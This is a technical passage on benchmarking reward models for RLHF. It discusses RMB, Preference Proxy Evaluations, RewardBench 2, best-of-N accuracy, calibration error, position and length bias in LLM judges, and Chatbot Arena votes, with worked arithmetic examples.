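*RM-OPD* (Su, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested several generative reward models with about seven billion parameters. One of them, RISE-Judge, got 444 of RewardBench's 447 mathematics pairs right (99.3%). It got 54.6% on the mathematics questions in RewardBench 2, where a model has to pick the one correct answer out of four. The larger number of answers may explain some of that drop.

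### The arithmetic of picking one answer from four

Suppose a reward model ranks the chosen answer above any one rejected answer 80% of the time, and has to rank it above three. If the three comparisons go wrong independently, the model succeeds in 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 51%, of cases. If the errors always coincide, so that the chosen answer loses to all three or to none, it succeeds in 80%. If no two errors fall on the same prompt, it succeeds in 40%.

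A scalar model will usually land somewhere between 51% and 80%, because the chosen answer has the same score in all three comparisons. If that score is too low, the answer will tend to lose several comparisons at once. The Bradley–Terry model has a standard extension to longer lists, the Plackett–Luce model, which gives a rough idea of the size of this effect. Winning 80% of the time means odds of 4 to 1 against each rejected answer, so

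P(chosen answer ranks first of four) = 4 / (4 + 1 + 1 + 1) = 57%

Random scores rank the correct answer first among four 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a pair. An LLM judge that flipped a coin for each of the three comparisons would get all three right only 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5), because its verdicts would be independent.

By the same formula, RISE-Judge's 54.6% with four answers corresponds to about 78% on pairs, far below its 99.3% on the older benchmark. The extra answers therefore explain only part of the drop, and the newer questions must be harder for this model as well.

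### Best-of-N accuracy in RMB

*RMB* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2025; first released in October 2024) uses both kinds of test. Its roughly 3,200 real user prompts cover 49 scenarios and come mostly from WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations. In 37 of the scenarios, such as translation or casual conversation, the better answer is the more helpful one. In the other 12, which concern harmful requests, it is the less harmful one.

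Fourteen language models wrote the answers. For each prompt, GPT-4 first listed up to five features that a good answer should have, then rated each answer from 1 to 5 by how many it had. The researchers paired answers with different ratings, leaving out pairs with a gap of 2.5 or more because those would be too easy. They report over 18,000 pairs, although the counts in their appendix add up to 17,131.

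For the best-of-N test, they built lists with one winner and two to five losers, all rated lower than the winner. The reward model passes a list only if it prefers the winner to every loser:

best-of-N accuracy = lists in which the winner beats every loser / all lists

These are the results for five of the 19 models they tested, as percentages:

| Model | Helpful, pairs | Helpful, best-of-N | Harmless, pairs | Harmless, best-of-N |
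|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (judge) | 81.5 | 63.9 | 81.4 | 68.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 83.8 | 70.5 | 76.4 | 51.8 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (judge) | 76.3 | 53.6 | 66.1 | 29.9 |
| Starling-RM-34B (scalar) | 77.4 | 60.4 | 79.5 | 67.4 |
| Eurus-RM-7b (scalar) | 81.8 | 67.9 | 69.3 | 54.3 |

Gemini and Starling are about one point apart on the helpfulness pairs, but Starling leads by almost seven on the best-of-N lists. Judges generally lost more than scalar models when moving from pairs to lists. On harmlessness, the average drop was 22 points for judges and 16 for scalar models. This may be because a scalar model scores the winner once for the whole list, while a judge decides each comparison separately and can make a mistake in any of them. Zhou and colleagues also report that judges sometimes gave neutral verdicts on harmful material because of their own safety policies.

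The best-of-N lists also spread the models' helpfulness scores more widely, with a standard deviation of 12.1 points compared with 7.6 for pairs. The two tests ranked the models in nearly the same order on helpfulness, with a rank correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.65 on harmlessness.

Two results in the harmlessness data look doubtful. The two Skywork critic models each scored exactly the same on the lists as on the pairs, 61.4% for one and 57.8% for the other. Every other model did much worse on the lists, so a copying error seems more likely than Zhou and colleagues' explanation, that the scores show that generative models are promising.

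RMB's scores measure agreement with GPT-4, which only partly matches agreement with people. Annotators who compared a random sample of pairs agreed with GPT-4's labels 75.4% of the time on helpfulness and 78.0% on harmlessness. Claude 3.5 Sonnet matched the labels on 83.8% of the helpfulness pairs, more often than people did. A still higher score might mean only that a model's choices are closer to GPT-4's.

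### Which score better predicts selection

Zhou and colleagues then checked whether either score predicts how useful a reward model is. Language models wrote five answers to each prompt, and each scalar reward model picked one. They ranked the reward models by the quality of their picks on outside benchmarks that covered general questions, difficult user requests and attempts to elicit harmful answers. They then compared this ranking with those from RMB and RewardBench.

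RMB's best-of-N scores generally predicted the ranking better than its pairwise scores, and RewardBench predicted it poorly. This is some evidence for testing with lists, but the ranking was based on best-of-five selection, which closely resembles the best-of-N test. RMB did not test PPO, because it is slow and unstable. Its leaderboard also includes only eight scalar models, too few for a precise rank correlation.

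Scores on pairs and on best-of-several lists can favor different models. Su and colleagues compared two ways of training a judge, their own method and ordinary reinforcement learning on mixed data. On RMB's creative-writing pairs, the judge trained with their method scored 65.0% and the other scored 67.7%. On the creative-writing lists, their method led by 52.3% to 47.0%. Working back from the percentages gives 151 lists, so the lead is eight lists and could be chance.

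List accuracy is more relevant than pairwise accuracy for best-of-N selection because it tests the same operation. Pairwise accuracy is still useful for finding which kinds of answer a reward model gets wrong, since each pair isolates one comparison. When a model fails on a list, readers can't tell which of the worse answers caused the failure unless the researchers also publish the individual comparisons.

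### What a win leaves out

Pairwise and best-of-N accuracy depend only on the order of the scores. A chosen answer that scores 2.31 against 2.30 counts the same as one that scores 9 against 1. A model can therefore rank answers correctly even if the gaps between its scores are the wrong size.

The size of the gaps between scores matters for PPO, where the reward is weighed against the drift penalty, but not for best-of-N selection, which only needs the highest score. If we multiply every reward by ten and keep the penalty the same, the policy will drift much further for the same improvement in answers, even though the reward model's accuracy is unchanged. Developers often rescale rewards to limit this, but a single rescaling can't correct a model whose gaps are too large on some prompts and too small on others. Lambert and colleagues found that the reward models they tested had very differently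 shaped score distributions, and they left open which shape would suit training best.

Accuracy also gives every error the same weight. Preferring dangerous medical advice to safe advice lowers the score as much as preferring a slightly clumsy paragraph to a slightly better one. RMB has GPT-4's ratings for each answer, which could be used to weight errors by severity, but its accuracy formula doesn't use them.

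Ties are also a problem. A reward model should give two equally good answers similar scores, but a benchmark that forces a choice rewards whichever model happens to match the label. In the first RewardBench, the chosen answer has to score higher, so equal scores don't count as a win. RewardBench 2 has a separate test for prompts with several equally correct answers.

Zhou and colleagues tried giving less weight to doubtful pairs. They had two language models with about 70 billion parameters judge each pair ten times, and measured confidence as the share of the 20 votes that went to the more popular answer. This measure did identify harder pairs, as human annotators agreed with one another 66% of the time on pairs with confidence below 0.7 and 79% on pairs above 0.9. But weighting pairs by confidence did not make the benchmark better at predicting best-of-five results. They suspect that the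 weighting favored pairs that were easy for large models, which made the test easier.

### Calibration

A reward model is calibrated if the probabilities that the Bradley–Terry formula computes from its scores match how often the labels favor each answer. Among pairs where the higher-scoring answer has a 70% chance of being preferred, the label should favor that answer about 70% of the time.

Calibration in this sense applies only to comparisons. A system that blocks unsafe answers based on a single score needs an extra step to convert that score into a probability, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out.

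The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. *RewardUQ* (2026) defines it for preference pairs by sorting the predictions into bins, for example 50–60%, 60–70% and so on. For each bin we take the difference between the average predicted probability and the share of predictions that came true, and then average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of pairs:

ECE = sum over bins of (pairs in bin / all pairs) × |share that came true − average predicted probability|

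Suppose a reward model gives its preferred answer a 60% chance of being right on 100 pairs and is right on 60 of them. On another 100 pairs it gives a 90% chance but is right on only 70. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.10, because the first group has no gap between confidence and accuracy, and the second has a gap of 0.20 and makes up half the pairs. Pairwise accuracy is 65%, and it would still be 65% if the model had given a 70% chance on the second group, which would have made its ECE zero.

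Multiplying all the scores by a positive constant can change a model's ECE but not its accuracy. If the two scores in every pair differ by 1, the predicted probability is 73%, and a model that is right 73% of the time has an ECE of about zero. Tripling the scores raises the predicted probability to 95% and the ECE to about 0.22, while the accuracy stays at 73%.

The best level of confidence depends on where the labels come from. If a program has checked that one solution is correct and the other is wrong, a perfect reward model should be almost certain. If the label records one person's choice between two summaries, and people agree on such choices 70% of the time, the model should be about 70% confident. A benchmark that keeps only one label per pair can show whether a model predicts disagreement correctly on average over many pairs, but not on a particular pair.

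In *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026), accuracy and calibration improved together. On RewardBench, an ordinary 32-billion-parameter Qwen model had an accuracy of 69.6% and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 26.7%. The best version of the paper's reward model had an accuracy of 90.9% and an ECE of 5.2%. This ECE measures confidence in whether an answer is bad, normal or good, so it isn't directly comparable with an ECE for pairs.

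Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, measured calibration across many of the reward models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard. They included models trained with the Bradley–Terry loss and left out the questions with several correct answers. For each prompt they converted the four scores into probabilities of being the best answer. The Plackett–Luce formula for this is

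P(answer i is best) = e^r(i) / (e^r(1) + e^r(2) + e^r(3) + e^r(4))

With scores of 2.3, 1.3, 1.3 and 0.3, the probabilities are 53%, 20%, 20% and 7%. The paper's appendix prints the formula without the exponentials. Taken literally, that formula could give negative probabilities, and adding 100 to every score would change the results, so the researchers probably use r for scores they have already exponentiated. They then put the probabilities for all the answers into ten equal-width bins and computed the ECE.

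Well-calibrated models also tended to be accurate, and calibration correlated strongly but not perfectly with the overall leaderboard score. The correlation was strongest for safety and for recognizing off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest that a small mistake in mathematics can make the whole answer wrong, while safety and relevance are more a matter of degree, so confidence can follow quality more closely.

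A reward model can have a low ECE and still be useless for choosing among answers. If it gave each of the four answers a 25% chance on every prompt, its ECE would be zero, because exactly a quarter of the answers are correct. Thies and colleagues also did not test whether better-calibrated reward models produce better policies, which they leave to future work. For now, the main reason to report ECE is that it reveals overconfidence, which accuracy doesn't measure.

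### Order effects in LLM judges

A scalar reward model reads each answer separately, so the order of the answers can't affect its scores. An LLM judge that compares two answers reads both in the same prompt, and its verdict may depend on which comes first (position bias). Zhou and colleagues instructed their judges not to let the order influence the decision. This instruction may help, but checking whether it worked requires running the comparison in both orders.

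Suppose a judge picks the first answer in 30% of pairs regardless of what the answers say, and is right on 90% of the rest, whatever the order. Its accuracy then depends on where the benchmark puts the chosen answer:

| Arrangement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Chosen answer always first | 93% |
| Chosen answer always second | 63% |
| Random order | 78% |

Random order removes the unfair advantage on average, but it doesn't show which verdicts came from position alone. To find those, the researcher runs each pair twice, swapping the order the second time, and checks whether the judge picks the same answer both times. This judge would contradict itself on 30% of pairs, and on the other 70% it would be right nine times out of ten.

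The researcher still has to decide how to count the contradictions. Treating each one as a tie worth half a point gives 78%. Requiring the right verdict in both orders gives 63%, and under that rule random guessing would score 25% instead of 50%. Two papers could therefore report quite different accuracies for the same judge on the same pairs, so readers need to know which rule each used.

Swapping the order of answers doubles the number of judgments, and longer lists require more. Comparing one winner with three losers in both orders takes six judgments. If the judge sees all four answers at once, there are 24 possible orders, though four are enough to put each answer in each position once. Rating each answer in a separate prompt avoids order effects but brings back frequent ties. Swapping also doesn't correct a judge's preference for longer answers, because it doesn't change their length.

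## Preference Proxy Evaluations: human votes and checkable answers

RMB's labels came from GPT-4. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), a benchmark that uses no labels from language models. One part uses votes by visitors to a website that compares chatbots, and the other uses answers that a program can mark right or wrong. The scores are a proxy for how good a chatbot would become if developers trained it with the reward model, and the team checked this by training nine chatbots.

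### Votes from Chatbot Arena

The website is Chatbot Arena, also known as LMArena and now simply as Arena. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes how a vote works. A visitor types a prompt and sees two answers side by side, labeled Model A and Model B. The visitor can continue the conversation before picking a winner, calling it a tie or rejecting both answers as bad. The site reveals which models wrote the answers only after the vote, so their reputations can't influence it.

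Frick and colleagues drew 50,000 of these comparisons, weighted so that each of 20 popular chatbots appeared about equally often. They removed duplicates, personal information and conversations that a moderation tool flagged as harmful, and kept 16,038 of the rest. The newest chatbots, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, date from mid-2024. The team chose chatbots already trained on human preferences because it expected these chatbots' answers to be harder to tell apart.

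The prompts cover more than 121 languages, but 55% are in English. Chinese and Russian have about 1,800 each, and no other language has more than 568. The Italian percentages are all consistent with a set of just 86 votes, so a gap of several points there is weak evidence of a real difference.

The paper credits these 16,038 votes to 6,120 people. However, its appendix gives the same number of people for a separate collection of 12,190 votes, with an average of 1.99 votes each. That average matches 12,190 divided by 6,120, so the 6,120 figure probably belongs to the separate collection. It is unclear how many people cast the 16,038 votes.

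### Thirty-two answers to each question

For the second part, Frick and colleagues took questions from five existing benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | How a program checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | general knowledge, multiple choice | compares the letter chosen |
| GPQA | graduate-level science, multiple choice | compares the letter chosen |
| MATH | competition mathematics | compares the final result |
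| MBPP-Plus | short Python programs | runs tests on the code |
| IFEval | instructions such as a word limit | checks each instruction |

Four fairly small models (Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini) each answered up to 500 questions per benchmark, 32 times per question. The researchers dropped every question that a model got right all 32 times or wrong all 32 times, because a reward model's choice of answer makes no difference on those. They also dropped most questions with fewer than 10% or more than 90% correct answers. They then took up to 128 of the remaining questions per model and benchmark, for a total of 2,555 questions and 81,760 answers.

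For MATH, a symbolic solver checks the answers and treats 1¾ and 7/4 as the same, which avoids BLEU's problem with "one half" and "0.5". On MBPP-Plus, some models wrote almost the same program every time, so the team told them to add comments explaining each part of the code, which made the programs more varied.

All 32 answers to a question come from the same model, so a reward model can't do well just by recognizing a stronger chatbot's style, as it might on some RewardBench pairs. The mistakes are also ones the answering model made on its own, whereas some benchmarks use errors that people inserted deliberately.

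### Seven ways to score the votes

The first measure is pairwise accuracy on the human votes, excluding ties. The other six use information about which chatbot wrote each response. The reward model's choices across all the comparisons give a win rate for each pair of chatbots and a ranking of all 20, which the researchers compare with those from human votes.

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
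| Spearman and Kendall correlations | how closely the reward model's ranking of the chatbots matches the voters' ranking |
| Row-wise Pearson correlation | how closely each chatbot's win rates against the other 19 match its win rates among voters |
| Separability | the share of the 190 chatbot pairs that the reward model tells apart with confidence |
| Confidence agreement | among pairs that the voters clearly separate, the share the reward model confidently puts in the same order, minus the share it confidently reverses |
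| Brier score | the average squared error of the reward model's probabilities that one chatbot ranks above another |

The Brier score penalizes confident mistakes. If a reward model's choices imply a 90% chance that one chatbot ranks above another, the penalty is 0.01 if it does rank higher and 0.81 if it doesn't. Separability doesn't depend on whether the ranking is correct. A rule that always picks the longer answer separates 76% of the chatbot pairs, but its confidence agreement is 36%.

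A reward model can rank chatbots very well and still judge single answers badly. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the lowest accuracy in the paper's overall results, 56.6%, yet its ranking of the chatbots had a Spearman correlation of 0.95 with the voters' ranking. Athene-RM-70B had an accuracy of 66.6% and a slightly lower correlation, 0.93. Each chatbot takes part in about 1,600 comparisons, so errors that favor no particular chatbot mostly cancel out. Always picking the longer answer gives an accuracy of 59.8% but a correlation of only 0.34, because the errors consistently favor the same wordy chatbots.

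The ranking measures therefore detect a bias toward particular chatbots well but barely detect random errors. Both matter in best-of-N selection or training, where the reward model judges individual answers.

### The best-of-K curve

The curve shows how often a reward model picks a correct answer as the number of candidates, K, grows from 1 to 32. (K here means the same as N in best-of-N.) For each K,

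score(K) = the share of samples of K answers in which the highest-scoring answer is correct

Suppose there are only four answers to a question:

| Answer | Reward score | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | no |
| B | 1.5 | yes |
| C | 0.5 | yes |
| D | 0.1 | no |

With one candidate, the pick is correct half the time. With two, there are six possible pairs. Three include A, which is wrong but has the highest score, and in the other three the reward model picks B or C, which are both right, so the pick is still correct half the time. With three candidates, three of the four possible samples include A, so the pick is correct only a quarter of the time. With all four, the reward model always picks A and is never correct.

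A perfect picker fails only if the sample has no correct answer. That happens in one of the six pairs (A and D) and never with three or four candidates.

| K | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Perfect picker | 0.50 | 0.83 | 1 | 1 |
| Gap | 0 | 0.33 | 0.75 | 1 |

PPE reduces each curve to three numbers. The maximum is the highest point, here 0.5. The end score is the value at the largest K, here 0. The error is the average squared difference in correctness between the picked answer and the best answer in the sample. Since an answer is either right (1) or wrong (0), this equals the average gap in the table, 0.52.

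There is no need to list every sample to draw the curve for 32 answers. If we rank n answers by reward score, the chance that the answer in place j is the pick is

P(place j is picked) = C(n − j, K − 1) / C(n, K)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The sample has to include that answer, and the other K − 1 answers have to come from the n − j below it. For the top answer the formula reduces to K/n. With 32 answers, the reward model picks its favorite 3% of the time at K = 1, half the time at K = 16, and always at K = 32.

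A falling curve is therefore a warning. As K grows, the picks come increasingly from the top of the reward model's ranking. The curve would stay flat if the scores were random, and it would keep rising if higher scores always meant a better chance of being correct. A fall on one question may be bad luck, but a fall over hundreds of questions means that the highest-scoring answers are wrong more often than those ranked slightly lower. The reward model must be overrating some feature of those wrong answers, and picking the highest-scoring answers exploits this flaw even though no policy was trained to find it.

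PPE also measures pairwise accuracy on five pairs per question, each with one correct and one incorrect answer, mainly because an LLM judge can't easily compare 32 answers at once. A fifth measure is the area under the ROC curve, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Before calculating it, the researchers rescale each question's scores to run from 0 to 1.

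In the example, B and C both score above D and below A, so correct answers beat wrong ones in two of the four possible pairs. Pairwise accuracy and the ROC area are both 0.5, the same as for random scores. Only the curve shows the failure at the top of the ranking, because at K = 4 this reward model never picks a correct answer, while random scores would pick one half the time.

The maximum can also miss it. On MBPP-Plus, always picking the longest answer reaches a maximum of 0.57, while two trained reward models, InternLM2-7B-Reward and Starling-RM-7B-Alpha, both reach 0.56. These values are probably the share of correct answers at K = 1, before any selection. The end score or the whole curve is a better guide to what happens with many candidates.

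### The 2024 results

These results from the original paper are now mainly of historical interest. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Method | Votes | Correctness, average | MBPP-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several LLM judges combined | 68.6 | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 67.3 | 68 | 54 |
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6 | 69 | 68 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 62.1 | 60 | 44 |
| Pick the longer answer | 59.8 | 46 | 31 |
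| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 59.3 | 61 | 49 |
| Llama-3-OffsetBias-RM-8B | 59.1 | 64 | 74 |

The best single judge, GPT-4o, matched 67.7% of the votes. Five trained reward models matched fewer of the votes than always picking the longer answer would. Little of this is due to chance, because even if a third of the votes were ties, the standard error would be only about half a percentage point.

On code, InternLM2-7B-Reward was clearly below chance, while Nemotron's 49% is too close to 50% to tell. The longer program was correct in only 31% of these pairs, so any reward model that favors length will tend to pick incorrect ones. OffsetBias was the best on code, but a developer who looked only at the votes would have rejected it because it did slightly worse there than the length rule.

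Science questions were hard for everyone. No method got more than 63% on GPQA, whereas Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached 86% on MATH.

Many of the best-of-K curves fell. On answers by GPT-4o mini, averaged over the five benchmarks, Athene-RM-70B's score peaked at 0.68 and ended at 0.63. The score for always picking the longest answer fell from 0.55 to 0.43.

*Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (2026) reuses these data to compare 14 scorers, including the length rule, with a strategy that deliberately ignores the content of the answers. This strategy always picks the same numbered answer for every question, such as the 17th, using whichever number turns out best in hindsight. In 30 of the 70 combinations of scorer and benchmark, the scorer did worse than this strategy at picking from 32 answers.

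Sample numbers are unrelated across questions, so the strategy can beat random picking only by luck. With about 500 questions, the luckiest of 32 numbers should beat random picking by roughly four percentage points. A reward model that scores below this strategy gains little or nothing from the content of the answers. The same analysis is more favorable to pairwise accuracy, which ranked the scorers in nearly the same order as their best-of-32 results did, with a median rank correlation of 0.86 across the five benchmarks.

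### Scores in 2026

Researchers still use PPE, usually reporting only its two accuracies. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Reward Models*, published this comparison in September 2026 (selected rows, in percent):

| Model | Votes | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 70.6 | 75.1 |
| GPT-4o (judge) | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (judge) | 67.3 | 69.2 |
| DeepSeek-GRM-27B (generative) | 64.7 | 59.8 |
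| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 64.2 | 63.2 |
| DRM-Multi-8B (their own) | 62.5 | 63.8 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 52.3 | 54.8 |

Since 2024, the best score on the votes has risen by only two points and the best correctness score by about six. Small models have improved much more. An earlier Skywork reward model scores 62.2 on the votes and 60.7 on correctness, and the newer one of the same size scores about 8 and 14 points higher. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet date from 2024, so the comparison doesn't show how well current chatbots would do as judges.

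Small generative reward models score lower. *Beyond Length Scaling* (2026) lists several with seven or eight billion parameters, and they match between 57.1% and 63.8% of human votes. Both versions of RM-R1-7B scored 57.1%, below the 59.8% from picking the longer answer.

Reward models also often fail to pick a correct answer in best-of-K selection. Wang and colleagues built reward models that produce many possible scores for each answer and average them. The accuracy of these models on PPE's correctness questions rose from 51% with two candidates to 56% with eight and 58% with 32. Perfect selection would reach 100% with 32, because every question in PPE has at least one correct answer. Some other reward models they tested leveled off or got worse with many candidates.

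### How much a vote can tell us

If people disagree about which answer is better, no reward model can match every vote. Suppose a share q of people prefer the more popular of two answers. A reward model that always picks the popular answer matches a random voter with probability q. Two random voters agree less often than that, with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

If q is 75%, two people agree only 62.5% of the time. A reward model can therefore agree with people more often than they agree with one another. On one of Stiennon and colleagues' three sets of summaries, their larger reward model matched labellers slightly more often than other labellers did.

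Wang and colleagues cite an agreement rate of about 63% for an older set of preference data from Anthropic. If every pair in such a set were equally divisive, the best possible accuracy would be about 75%. If people instead agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on the rest, it would be 63%. We can't tell from an average agreement rate which case is closer to the truth. PPE has only one vote per pair, so we can't calculate even the average for it.

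How much people disagree depends heavily on what they are judging. Wang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several people judged the same material. In one, 43% of answers received helpfulness ratings at least two points apart on a scale from 0 to 4. In the other, 46% of pairs had at least one person preferring each answer. But when people judged which answer was less harmful, their judgments were fully consistent in 87% of cases. A score of 70% could therefore be close to the limit for a casual request but poor for a safety question.

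Results on newer Arena votes suggest that reward models can still improve. In *DualEval*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested two reward models on pairs from later releases of Arena data, leaving out ties. One is Arena's own model, which has 32 billion parameters, was trained on over five million human preference pairs, and is not publicly available. The other is the Skywork model that leads the 2026 table above.

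| Prompts | Pairs | Arena's reward model | Skywork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 195 | 73.9% | 57.3% |
| Mathematics | 120 | 87.5% | 70.8% |
| Other expert subjects | 200 | 71.5% | 65.5% |
| Everyday requests | 376 | 74.2% | 59.6% |

Over all 891 pairs, this comes to about 75% for Arena's model and 62% for Skywork, which had matched 70.6% of PPE's votes. Perhaps newer chatbots write answers that are harder for Skywork to tell apart. Skywork may also have trained on PPE's votes, which have been public since 2024. Frick and colleagues warn that this could happen with reward models. They point out that Arena can collect new votes at any time, but two years later Wang and colleagues were still using the original 16,038.

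Even a perfect match with the votes would have limited meaning, because Arena's model may have learned voters' biases along with their good judgment. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* reports that voters' standards have risen over time, so votes from 2024 may not reflect what people would choose now.

### Length, formatting and persuasion

The longer answer won about 60% of PPE's decisive votes. A longer answer may contain more of what voters asked for, so this doesn't prove that they are biased. But favoring longer answers can do harm where those answers are more often wrong. On coding prompts, voters chose the longer answer 61% of the time, whereas on MBPP-Plus the longer of two programs was the correct one only 31% of the time. The comparison is rough because the two sets contain different prompts and answers.

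PPE reports separate scores for the votes in which the shorter answer won. Starling-RM-34B matched 39% of these, against 63% of all votes. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward matched 63% of them, against 59% of all votes. We calculate from these figures that Starling chose the longer answer in about 72% of all pairs and Nemotron in about 49%. Starling therefore favored longer answers more than the voters did, while Nemotron didn't favor them. That probably lowered Nemotron's accuracy on the votes, although it may be the safer behavior in training.

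Arena's remedy for its leaderboard is style control. The leaderboard uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn votes into a rating for each chatbot, and style control adds a term for differences in style:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(rating A − rating B + w · (style A − style B)))

Style here means length and the amount of markdown formatting, such as headings, lists and bold text. The weight w is estimated along with the ratings. Suppose two chatbots are equally good, but one writes longer answers and wins 60% of the votes for that reason. Without the style term, its rating would be 0.41 higher than the other's. If longer answers win 60% of the time whichever chatbot writes them, the style term accounts for this advantage and the two ratings are equal.

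Frick and colleagues applied style control to the nine chatbots they had trained with reward models. All nine lost between 2 and 7 points on the Arena scale, while the three untrained chatbots in the comparison changed by at most one point. Training apparently added a little style to the nine chatbots' answers, though the changes are smaller than the uncertainty of about 10 points either way. Other voting sites have also adopted style control. *RSI Arena* (2026), for example, lists ratings with and without it.

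Style control has two weaknesses as a fix for PPE. It treats length as separate from quality, so a chatbot may lose credit for details that people found useful. It also corrects the chatbots' ratings but leaves the individual votes unchanged, so a reward model that favors length still gains accuracy on them.

Wrong answers that sound convincing are harder to correct for. People often ask a chatbot a question because they don't know the answer, so they can't easily tell whether the reply is right. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that preference leaderboards measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions. It relies partly on earlier research that found some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Arena and published only the best result, and that the site had shown closed models more often than open ones. These practices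 distort a leaderboard more than they distort single votes, and PPE's equal sampling of the 20 chatbots removes some of the imbalance. The claim about persuasion is an interpretation, since none of these findings shows how often voters choose a wrong answer.

PPE offers weak evidence of such errors. As a judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet identified the correct answer in 86% of the MATH pairs but agreed with only 72% of the votes on mathematical prompts. Some voters may have chosen a wrong solution. In other cases, both solutions may have been right and the voter preferred the clearer one. Nobody checked whether the mathematical answers shown to voters were correct, so we can't tell how often each happened.

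### What the correctness labels add

Frick and colleagues address these problems by reporting both parts of PPE. Headings and a confident tone don't affect whether code passes its tests, so a reward model that has learned only what pleases voters should do badly on the correctness questions. The length rule's low scores support this prediction.

The approach assumes that experts always prefer a correct answer to an incorrect one. This is reasonable for a finished calculation, but less so when the correct answer is a lucky guess. Partly for this reason, the researchers dropped questions for which fewer than 10% of the answers were correct. But GPQA questions have four choices, so random guessing is right 25% of the time, well above that cutoff. A reward model that gives a low score to nonsense ending in the right letter then loses a point. This may be one reason GPQA scores are so close to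 chance.

The label also depends only on the final result, so it gives no credit for a clearer explanation or a safer program. Because the team removed harmful conversations from the votes and included no safety questions, PPE doesn't test whether a reward model can recognize a dangerous answer.

*DualEval* shows what can happen when researchers combine the two kinds of evidence. It ranks chatbots, not reward models. Li and colleagues gave 18 chatbots a mix of questions with checkable answers and open-ended prompts from Arena. Arena's reward model stood in for voters on the open-ended prompts. The researchers then estimated one ability for each chatbot and a difficulty and a sharpness for each question, so that

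P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sharpness · (ability − difficulty)))

The same abilities have to explain both the correct answers and the preferences. These are the rank correlations between the resulting rankings:

| Subject | Correctness ranking and preference ranking | Combined ranking and correctness ranking | Combined ranking and preference ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
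| Mathematics | 0.57 | 0.99 | 0.73 |
| Other expert subjects | 0.70 | 0.89 | 0.94 |

In mathematics, the chatbots with the most correct answers were often not the ones that scored best on open-ended prompts. The combined ranking for mathematics stayed very close to the correctness ranking. How much each measure influences a combined score thus depends on the data as well as on how the researchers weight it. PPE reports its two parts separately, which avoids having to choose a weighting.

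Correctness labels made the rankings more stable. When Li and colleagues replaced Arena's reward model with Skywork, the new combined rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.96, 0.99 and 0.84 in the three subjects. Everyday requests have no checkable answers to label, so their ranking depended almost entirely on the choice of reward model, and the correlation was only 0.25.

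## Separate scores for separate skills and preferences

PPE gives one score for votes and one for correctness. RewardBench 2, which Malik and colleagues released in June 2025, scores six skills separately, and its overall score is the plain average of the six. The machine-learning conference ICLR published the paper in 2026, and its poster page calls the benchmark *RewardEval*.

The top two models at launch, Gemini 2.5 Flash (used as a judge) and QRM-Gemma-2-27B (a scalar model), had average scores half a point apart. But Gemini was 18 points better on precise instructions and 11 better on mathematics, while QRM was 13 points better on factual accuracy and 9 better at spotting off-topic answers. A developer who needs only instructions and mathematics would choose Gemini, which averaged 68.2 on those two skills to QRM's 53.6. For factual accuracy and safety alone, QRM would be the better choice,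 with an average of 87.2 to Gemini's 78.3.

An average can rise while one skill gets much worse. *VERA* (2026) describes a method for further training LLM judges on public judgments and Chatbot Arena preferences, with no safety objective. For a 14-billion-parameter judge, this raised the RewardBench 2 average from 67.06 to 67.35, but accuracy on Safety fell from 81.09% to 57.29%. The other five scores must have risen by about five points on average to offset that loss. An eight-billion-parameter judge lost 31 points on Safety but less than two points on the average.

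### How the six domains work

The paper gives the number of prompts as 1,865 in one place and 1,876 in another. The counts for the six domains add up to 1,865, so that figure is probably right.

| Domain | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | accurate | contain factual errors |
| Precise Instruction Following | 160 | obeys an added constraint | break the constraint |
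| Math | 183 | correct | wrong |
| Safety | 450 | declines, fully or in part | comply |
| Focus | 495 | answers the question asked | answer a slightly different question |
| Ties | 102 | several equally correct answers | wrong |

About 70% of the prompts, those for Factuality, Precise Instruction Following, Math and Focus, come from real chatbot conversations that WildChat had collected but not released. Many other benchmarks reuse prompts from the tests that developers later run on finished chatbots, which can exaggerate how well the benchmarks predict those test results. Malik and colleagues compared their prompts with 20 such tests and found no overlap.

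The answers come from 20 language models or, in some cases, from people. The variety matters because reward models slightly favor text from the language model they were built on. In a test on 977 separate prompts, reward models built on Llama, Qwen and Tulu each ranked their own family's answers higher than the other reward models did.

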